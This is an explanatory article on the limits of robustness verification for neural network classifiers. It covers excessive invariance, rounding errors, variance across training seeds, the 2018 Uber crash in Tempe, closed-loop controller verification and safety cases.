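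Adversarial training looked more useful on video, in tests of whether models stayed correct across nearly identical frames. On one collection, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction. But their accuracy was much lower to begin with, and on the hardest frames those based on ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

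The low correlations are for averages over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better. One exception among the natural tests was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. A model trained on a mixture of artificial image changes scored 11.2 points higher on it than predicted.

More recent models show a similar mismatch. *DINOv3* reports that DINOv2 has a better ImageNet-C score than SigLIP 2 (24.1 against 30.0, where lower is better) but is less accurate on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions (66.4% against 78.6%). DINOv3 does well on both tests, scoring 19.6 on ImageNet-C and 79.0% on ObjectNet. A model can therefore have both kinds of robustness, but developers have to test for each separately.

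## What can a passed robustness check miss in the classifier?

A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, however often it is wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to argue that developers should check whether a classifier responds to meaningful changes in its input as well as whether it ignores irrelevant ones.

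### Stable but wrong labels

Useful classifiers also make stable errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports results for three networks on 10,000 test images each. Fashion MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing, and the margins are in the L2 norm:

| Data set | Margin | Proved robust | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
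| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% |

On CIFAR-10, about 10% of the images had a label that was robust but wrong. These images made up more than a fifth of those with a robustness proof.

Tests that count only the images the classifier labels correctly exclude these cases, but developers can't run such tests on new images once the classifier is in use, because people haven't labelled those images yet.

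### Ignoring changes that matter

If the correct class changes somewhere in the noise box, a proof that the classifier gives every input in the box the same label also proves that it mislabels some of them.

Researchers call this failure excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that neural networks are too sensitive to some irrelevant changes and not sensitive enough to many relevant ones. On MNIST and ImageNet, the researchers could alter the class-determining content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations.

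The 2019 paper gives the example of a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes most noise, because most MNIST pixels are far from the threshold. But it also removes faint strokes, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to an image of a 1.

A second example uses points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point has 500 features, and the classifier must decide which sphere it is on. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre using only 490 features is right on nearly 100% of test points. But changing the other ten features can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's label. A robustness check cannot detect this error because it only tests whether the label changes.

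In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that the problem also affects networks with robustness proofs. They tested an MNIST network proven to label 87% of the test images correctly under any L∞ noise of up to 0.4. For each of 100 test images, a program looked for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved each pixel towards that image by at most 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand within the same limit.

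Forty people labelled the altered images. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new one. This happened for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, so it agreed with people on only 63% of them, and it agreed with people on just 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the old label on images that people read as a different digit.

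A margin of 0.4 is very large for these images because it allows a black pixel to rise to 0.4 and a white one to fall to 0.6, which leaves little contrast between them. At a margin of 0.5, every image's box contains the same uniform grey image, so a classifier could be robust on every image only if it gave them all the same label.

Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because MNIST images are unusually tidy. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that an image shows an 8, and noise of up to 0.4 barely changes that number. A network can do well on the test set by relying on such clues, although people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

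Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to withstand noise up to different margins, and those trained with larger margins agreed with people less often on the altered images. Even training with margins below 0.1 reduced agreement. A direct comparison at a margin of 0.3 is less reliable, partly because people changed their answer for only about a fifth of the 100 images. On those images, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did, but in the 2019 paper the ordinary network never agreed with people on such images either.

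A better measure of distance could in principle solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. A perfect measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so a program could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

The L2 norm doesn't reliably distinguish a change in what an image shows from harmless noise. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was a change of size 19, and random noise of the same size was invisible. A classifier with a margin of 19 on that picture would have to give it the same label after either change. The ImageNet guarantees from randomised smoothing have much smaller radii, mostly 3 or less, so excessive invariance is a more immediate concern for MNIST.

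### Counterexamples that are not errors

A box that contains more than one true class can also make a good classifier fail the check. For example, noise may turn an untidy 0 into something that looks just as much like a 6. If the classifier then outputs "6", the verifier has found a valid counterexample, but a person might not consider that output a mistake.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They used α,β-CROWN to find counterexamples for three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. They counted the new label on a counterexample as reasonable if enough other networks also chose it: at least three of nine for MNIST, and at least four of thirteen for CIFAR-10.

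By this standard, 5.7% of the MNIST counterexamples and 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 ones were false alarms. The paper's headline figures of 6.9% and 1.95% each cover only one network. The researchers checked the counterexamples for these two networks by hand, and their counts give higher rates of 11.4% for MNIST and 5.7% for CIFAR-10, although the paper lists the MNIST rate as 12.86%.

Afzal and colleagues then changed the requirement to accept any label that was reasonable for the original image according to the group's outputs. On the MNIST network they checked by hand, this cut the false alarms to 3.2% of counterexamples and raised the number of images proved robust from 294 to 307. However, the networks in the group were trained on the same kind of data as the network under test, so they may share some of its mistakes, which the new requirement would then accept.

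### Inputs between and beyond the checked boxes

A local proof covers every input in its box and no others. Suppose a classifier has one feature, and a verifier proves that it reports "low" everywhere within 0.05 of the inputs 0.2 and 0.4. The boxes run from 0.15 to 0.25 and from 0.35 to 0.45, so the classifier could still report "high" at 0.3. With a margin of 0.1, the boxes would meet at 0.3 and the proofs would cover everything from 0.1 to 0.5.

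Closing every gap is practical only when there are few features. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, a box with a margin of 0.05 is 0.1 wide, so covering the domain takes 10 boxes for one feature, a million for six, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image.

A random sample of inputs can still support a statistical conclusion. If a verifier proves robustness at 60% of 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real use, the share for future inputs is probably between 58% and 62%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds at all 3,000, it would fail at no more than about 0.1% of future inputs, with the same confidence. Neither result identifies which future inputs are robust. Both assume conditions stay the same, so they may not hold after a change of sensor or location.

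A fast enough verifier can check each new input as it arrives. The method that Murray tested takes about a millisecond per image, after some precomputation. In use, the classifier receives a noisy input, and nobody knows the noise-free one. But if the noise is within the margin, the region of that size around the noisy input contains the noise-free one. Proving that the label is the same throughout this region therefore shows that the noise did not change it, though the label may still be wrong.

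A passed check can also miss noise that is larger than the margin or of a different kind. Tramèr and colleagues note that an MNIST network trained to withstand L∞ noise of up to 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. A margin in one norm can also be much smaller in another. For an MNIST image, a proof for L2 noise of up to 0.3 covers changing every pixel at once by only 0.3/28, or about 0.011, which is less than three grey levels. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, which is far outside either margin.

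### Rounding errors

Most neural network verifiers assume that the network calculates with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. The correct answer is 1, which the computer gets if it uses the 64-bit format or subtracts before adding 1. Szász (2025) points out that verifying a theoretical network is therefore a different problem from verifying the deployed one.

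Rounding can break even simple mathematical rules. The function SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which some networks use between layers, should never fall as *x* rises. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.9374999 at *x* = 15.000003.

Murray tested whether such errors can invalidate a robustness proof, using a verifier whose code Tobler and colleagues had proved correct on the assumption that the network uses real numbers. A search program took a test image, found a nearby image with a different label, and narrowed the gap between them until it reached the decision boundary. There it found pairs of images with different labels, even though the verifier had proved one robust within a margin that included the other.

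These margins were far too small to matter in practice with 32-bit arithmetic. The errors were larger with 16-bit formats, which save memory and computing time, and the false proofs covered more meaningful margins.

Like the method of Leino and colleagues, the verifier requires the gap between the scores, *m*, to exceed *L*ε, where *L* limits how fast the gap can change. Murray's solution is to add *E*, an upper bound on the effect of rounding:

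*m* > *L*ε + *E*

This test rejected all the false proofs the search had produced. On ordinary test images, it reduced the share proved robust from 95.74% to 95.50% for MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10. Most of the CIFAR-10 images no longer proved robust may still be robust, because *E* is a cautious bound, often much larger than the actual error. Measuring some of the rounding error directly helped. It left 25.57% of CIFAR-10 images both correct and proved robust, compared with 35.95% when rounding was ignored. For 16-bit arithmetic, the bound was so large that the method could not prove any test image robust.

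A developer who changes the number format, hardware or software after verification therefore has to check whether the proof still applies. This is easier if the verifier has proved that the correct class leads by some margin. If that lead is at least 0.01 throughout the box and the change moves each score by at most 0.001, the lead is still at least 0.008. For tree ensembles, VoTE reproduces the arithmetic of the library that trained the model, but the proof applies to the deployed program only if that program uses the same arithmetic.

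### Wrong verdicts and borderline counterexamples

Another way to account for rounding is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers for the programming language C on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and the wrong one in 3%. The rest were inconclusive, often because a tool ran out of time or memory. The test did not include specialised neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, so the 3% figure is not an error rate for them.

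Of 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms about violations that did not exist, and 10 were false proofs. All 10 false proofs came from one tool, PeSCo, which reported 34 proofs. The other seven tools reported 231 proofs, all for properties that held.

Counterexamples are normally easy to confirm by running the network, but rounding makes this unreliable when two scores are almost equal. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that a network could produce different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so the counterexample could violate the property on the computer that found it but not on the one that checked it. They published the results both with and without a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

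A tolerance creates another problem because it slightly changes the property. One tool could prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the loosened version, and the competition might have to count both answers as correct.

Ladner and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter rule for VNN-COMP 2026. A counterexample's input must lie within the permitted region, with no tolerance, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise other tools.

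For example, suppose a tool submits a counterexample that should keep "stop sign" from being the top-scoring label, but in the organisers' software "stop sign" still scores highest by 0.00005. That tool is rewarded, and a tool that claimed a proof is not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of such borderline cases still depends on the software and hardware that run the network.

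### Different random seeds

Robustness can also vary greatly between networks that seem almost identical. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, then used α,β-CROWN to check its robustness on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

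They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, which they trained to at least 84% accuracy. The table shows the share of images proved robust at some of the margins they tested:

| Data set | ε | Average of ten networks | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
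| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

Accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points for MNIST and 0.198 for Mars frost. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have very different certified robustness.

The choice of margin exaggerates the difference on MNIST. The average share fell by almost 60 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, so two networks that differ slightly in how much noise they can withstand can get very different scores. At this rate, a difference of about 0.001 in the noise they can withstand would account for the standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of the variation may also come from timeouts, which count as unproved.

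Le and Cao compared their results with 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest improvements in these papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao argue that differences between seeds could explain such gains. This is a good reason to train each network several times, but their evidence is indirect because they used ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for certified robustness may vary less.

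One reply is that a proof concerns the deployed network, so the robustness of other networks is irrelevant. A developer could train ten networks and deploy the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test data, which makes the selected network's score an unreliable guide to new inputs. They also argue that if changing the seed makes a large difference, the networks have probably not learned the real structure of the task.

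To test whether the best networks stay ahead on other images, they split the 100 images into two halves and compared each network's results. For MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For Mars frost, it fell as low as 0.311, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only ten networks and 50 images per half. With an average of 62% of images proved robust, choosing 100 images at random could alone produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, close to the observed 5.9.

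The proofs for the chosen network remain valid however its developer chose it, but they apply only to the inputs checked. Estimating the network's robustness on other inputs requires a sample that wasn't used to choose it. If the developer retrains the network, even with the same data and design, the proofs no longer apply and the verifier has to check the new network from the beginning.

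## Why does a robust classifier not make a safe system?

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that noise robustness and plausibility of range are generally not enough for safety, because safety engineers usually set richer requirements for software. For example, an automatic brake might have to start braking within 0.2 seconds whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path and less than 40 metres away. This requirement refers to a person, a distance, a deadline and a brake, whereas noise robustness only compares the classifier's outputs for similar inputs.

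Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system. In her view, accidents often arise from interactions among parts, people and surroundings, even when every part works as specified. For example, a classifier and a brake can both meet their specifications, but the car can still hit someone if the classifier's answer comes too late for the brake to stop the car. If the same classifier sorted holiday photos, it would be just as robust, but its errors would not injure anyone.

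### When do errors cause harm?

Suppose a camera classifier makes 10 decisions a second, and each is wrong with probability 1 in 10,000. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, of which 3.6 are wrong on average. The braking system fails only if three decisions in a row are wrong. If errors are independent, the probability that any three consecutive decisions are all wrong is 1 in 10¹². This gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, or one in about 28 million hours of driving.

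Errors in video are rarely independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. Let r be the probability that an error in one frame repeats in the next. If the overall error rate stays the same, 3.6(1 − r) runs of errors start each hour, and a fraction r² of them last for at least three frames. The number of braking failures per hour is therefore:

3.6(1 − r)r²

| Probability that an error repeats | Wrong decisions per hour | Average time between braking failures |
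|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent errors) | 3.6 | 28 million hours |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 2,800 hours |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 31 hours |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 hours |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but the brakes fail about 8 million times as often in the last row as in the first.

The harm also depends on timing. Three frames take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 6 metres. This delay hardly matters if the obstacle is 100 metres away, but it can cause a crash if the car has only just enough room to stop. A long run of errors on an empty road may have no effect, but engineers cannot assume that most errors will happen on empty roads, because a classifier may fail mainly on people in unusual positions.

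In this example, noise robustness mostly prevents the less dangerous errors. Random sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so it tends to cause isolated errors, which the braking system ignores. A classifier that mistakes an unfamiliar object for a shadow may do so in every frame, and greater robustness would make that mistake more consistent.

A classifier that is not robust can also be part of a safe system. Suppose slight noise changes the answers of a classifier that looks for tumours in medical scans. If a doctor also examines every scan, and the hospital follows up whenever either finds something, a tumour that the doctor sees will be followed up even if the classifier misses it. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) likewise treats the low robustness of neural networks separately from whether it causes a security or safety problem. But a human double-check only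 works if the person is paying attention.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Using data from the car, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

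The system labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
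|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

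The system therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that none of them would cross in front of the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible.

Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Uber had also designed the system to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when this wait began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow down gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

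Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second delay began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full strength at once. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

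The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She looked up only about a second before impact. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of safeguards against their complacency. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber could have foreseen the danger because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block.

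### Would a more stable classifier have prevented the crash?

A stable label would have preserved the record of the woman's earlier positions, but the system might still have failed to predict that she would cross. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system mostly predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact without predicting that she would cross. A longer record might have revealed her sideways movement, but the data are not enough to tell. With a stable label of "other", the system would have treated her as stationary until she was already in the car's path.

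A stable "pedestrian" label would have been more useful, because the system could then predict a crossing path from the person's observed speed. The label therefore had to be correct as well as stable.

Noise robustness might not even have kept the label stable. The woman moved and the car approached her between sensor readings, so the inputs could change by much more than a local robustness proof allows. The system also combined data from lidar (which measures distances with laser light), radar and cameras, so a proof about a classifier for one sensor would not necessarily apply to the final label.

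Uber could fix the problem with path prediction without making the labels more stable. After the crash, it changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard to make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its newer software. Uber reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation does not show how much each change contributed.

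A more stable classifier would not have switched Volvo's braking back on or made the operator watch the road. But better perception could have helped indirectly, because Uber would have had less reason to delay braking if there had been fewer false alarms.

### Verifying the whole control loop

A verifier needs both the network that controls a vehicle and a model of the vehicle to prove anything about the vehicle's behaviour. Closed-loop verification starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of distances and speeds. The verifier calculates every command the network could give in those states and every state the vehicle could reach before the next command, then repeats the process from the new states. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for the period checked. As with interval bounds for a network, the calculated ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

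Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems of this kind. In one problem, a network controls a car's acceleration while the car ahead brakes. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, at about 30 and 32 metres per second. A tool called CORA took 3.2 seconds to prove that, for the first five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds.

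Another problem concerns a set of classifiers that help aircraft avoid collisions. Once a second, they choose one of nine instructions for the pilot, such as "do not descend". The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for 10 seconds. The pilot can respond to most instructions with several accelerations. CORA checked two cases, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

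| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same classifiers keep the aircraft far enough apart with one pilot but not with the other.

CORA reported results for 23 versions of the 12 problems. It proved the requirement in 14, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. One of the proofs, for balancing a pole on a cart, covered a smaller range of starting states than the competition had specified.

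Training for robustness made one of these proofs much faster. In a problem where a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained to handle uncertain inputs.

All these proofs assume that the equations describe the vehicle correctly. They don't cover perception errors, because the controllers receive numbers such as distance and speed instead of camera images. They also cover only a limited time, usually a few seconds.

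### Proving safety without a time limit

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that avoids the time limit by dividing the proof in two. Engineers first write a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are allowed in each state. They use a logic for physical systems to prove that any controller that follows this rule will keep the system safe indefinitely. A verifier then checks that the network follows the rule.

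A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows how this works. A car approaches another that is travelling at constant speed. Let p be the distance between them, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the maximum braking. The car needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing the gap, so a collision is avoidable if:

p > v²/(2B)

Suppose the controller can change its command every T seconds. It can safely hold its speed until the next command if enough distance will remain afterwards:

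p − vT > v²/(2B)

A car travelling at 10 m/s with a maximum braking deceleration of 5 m/s² takes 10 metres to stop. If it receives a command every 0.1 seconds, it travels 1 metre between commands, so it may hold its speed only when the obstacle ahead is at least 11 metres away. Otherwise, it must brake fully. For example, it may hold its speed at 12 metres but must brake at 10.5 metres.

If the first condition holds before one command, following the rule ensures that it holds before the next, and so on for the whole trip. The verifier therefore only has to check that the network's command is permissible in every state that meets the first condition. Like noise robustness, this is a property of the network alone, but a separate proof connects it to the car's movement. The property also allows the network's command to change abruptly between two similar states, as long as both commands are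 permissible.

Existing network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and the rule contains v², so Teuber and colleagues had to extend them. Their program, Mosaic, replaces curved limits with linear approximations, then checks more exactly any counterexamples the approximation may have caused. For networks that advise aircraft when to climb or descend, they proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and found all the regions with counterexamples in others.

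These guarantees still depend on the physical model. In the cruise-control example, the guarantee holds only if the car ahead keeps a constant speed and the network receives the true distance and closing speed. If a camera classifier supplies wrong values, the network may apply the rule for the wrong state.

### Which perception errors can a system tolerate?

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) starts from the control system and works out which perception errors it can tolerate. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more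 than 35 degrees away from it.

The researchers divided the position into three ranges (left, centre and right) and the direction into three (left, straight and right). They first showed that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. They then let the network give any of the nine possible estimates at each step, and calculated which estimates could lead the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.

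For example, suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees to the right. Three estimates are acceptable:

- right of the line and pointing right, which is correct
- right of the line and pointing straight
- on the line and pointing right

The controller turns the aircraft left for all three estimates. The other six are unsafe because they make it go straight or turn right. A network can switch among the three acceptable estimates, and so fail to be robust, while the aircraft still gets the right command. If the network instead consistently outputs "on the line and pointing straight", it is robust but steers the aircraft off the taxiway.

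Keeping a classifier's estimates within a plausible range is also not enough to make a system safe. TaxiNet's estimates of an aircraft's position and direction always lie within the safe limits, but Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that the aircraft itself can still exceed those limits.

The researchers considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet avoids dangerous estimates, because the network is so large and its camera images are unpredictable. They instead proposed a monitor that checks the network's estimates while the aircraft is moving. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it accepts only sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe from a known starting point. Calculating its rules took only 82 seconds, even with 303 possible estimates.

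The proof assumes that the simplified model of the aircraft is accurate and that the system responds safely when the monitor rejects an estimate. The system will probably face a rejection eventually. The researchers used TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images to calculate that the probability of a rejection approaches 100% as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though it rises more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

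Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, also verified an aircraft taxiing system by dividing it into parts. They found that contracts need to state requirements as probabilities to allow for imperfect parts.

### Designing a controller for an imperfect classifier

A developer can also adapt the controller to the classifier's errors. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) searches simulations for cases in which perception errors make a vehicle unsafe. The method uses these cases to build a simple model of the errors and design a controller that can handle them. It repeats these steps until it finds a controller that keeps the vehicle safe despite perception failures. The method produced safe controllers in simulations of lane keeping and automatic braking.

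*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie et al., 2024) uses local robustness as one sign of whether to trust a classifier's answer. In its main example, a classifier predicts whether a mobile robot will collide with another moving object if it continues to its next stop. The robot can either continue or wait and check again. It must have at least a 90% chance of finishing its journey without a collision, but waiting makes the journey longer.

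Two checks run whenever the classifier gives an answer. One requires a confidence of at least 80%, and the other requires a proof of local robustness with an L2 margin of 0.05. The researchers used test data to measure how often the classifier is right for each combination of results. For example, when the robot was not on a collision course, answers that passed the confidence check were right 95% of the time, but those that failed it were right only 50% of the time.

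The controller can then wait more often after a doubtful answer. Calinescu and colleagues modelled the journey as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. A program calculated the collision risk and expected journey time for every combination of waiting probabilities in steps of 0.1. The researchers kept the controllers that met the 90% requirement and offered the best compromises between risk and time.

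Using either check gave better compromises than using neither, and using both gave the best results. Local robustness was slightly more useful than confidence for the robot, but confidence was much more useful in a second example, in which a car decides when to alert an inattentive driver. In the car example, none of the controllers designed as if the classifier were always right met the requirements.

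The researchers evaluated the controllers only in simulation, and the calculated probabilities apply only if the test data represent real use. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses part of this problem by monitoring the inputs for changes and updating the classifier and the controller. A duplicate set of components lets the robot keep working during the update.

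The model in the 2024 paper also assumes that each new check is independent of the classifier's earlier errors. If the robot waits and then sees almost the same scene, the classifier may repeat its mistake. As in the braking example, the real risk could then be much higher than calculated.

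## How is robustness evidence used in safety cases and standards?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, and gives the reasons the remaining risk from each is acceptable. A robustness proof can be part of the evidence if the argument connects it to a hazard.

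### Four goals for a neural network

In 2003, neural networks in safety-critical work were mostly restricted to giving advice, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for trusting them with more. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, outlined what such an argument would have to show. Their top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical context. Four goals support it:

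1. The network computes the intended function, or at least a part of it for which engineers have dealt with all the hazards.
2. Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so further learning does not spoil answers that were right before.
3. It tolerates faults in its inputs.
4. It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Noise robustness mainly supports the third goal, but Kurd and Kelly define a fault as any input outside the specified set. A reading of −5 metres from a broken distance sensor is a fault, and the error may be far larger than any noise margin. If a working sensor reports 62 metres instead of 60, the input is still permitted, so it is not strictly a fault, and any mistake it causes falls under the first goal. A robustness proof for small errors therefore covers only part of the third goal, and how much it covers depends on how engineers specify the input set.

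Kurd and Kelly want the network either to detect and suppress faulty inputs or to remain in a safe state, but they treat this goal as optional because some applications may not need it. A simple check in front of the network can reject faulty inputs such as negative distances.

For the fourth goal, they suggest monitoring the outputs or bounding them. As with plausibility of range, bounds help little with a classifier, because "clear" is a permitted answer even when a collision is coming. Their definition of a hazardous output also includes departures from the intended function, so for classifiers this goal largely amounts to requiring correct classifications.

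### From a hazard to a proof

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest tracing a system's safety requirements down to patterns of inputs and outputs that a verifier can check. For example, the two-feature collision classifier reports "collision" if the scaled speed is at least as large as the scaled distance. If the distance scale ends at 100 metres and the speed scale at 25 metres per second, the classifier warns the driver whenever a collision is at most four seconds away.

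Suppose also that the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the car brakes at 5 m/s². At a closing speed of V, avoiding a collision takes 1.5V + V²/10 metres. The chain from hazard to evidence is:

| Step | Collision warning |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car approaches another vehicle and the driver gets no warning in time |
| System requirement | Warn whenever the distance is at most 1.5V + V²/10 metres |
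| Classifier requirement | Report "collision" in all these states, even if the readings are noisy |
| Noise model | Distance and speed can each be wrong in either direction, in any combination |
| Margin | 3 metres and 0.75 m/s, which is 0.03 on both scales |
| Verification result | Holds only for closing speeds between 2.7 and 22.3 m/s |
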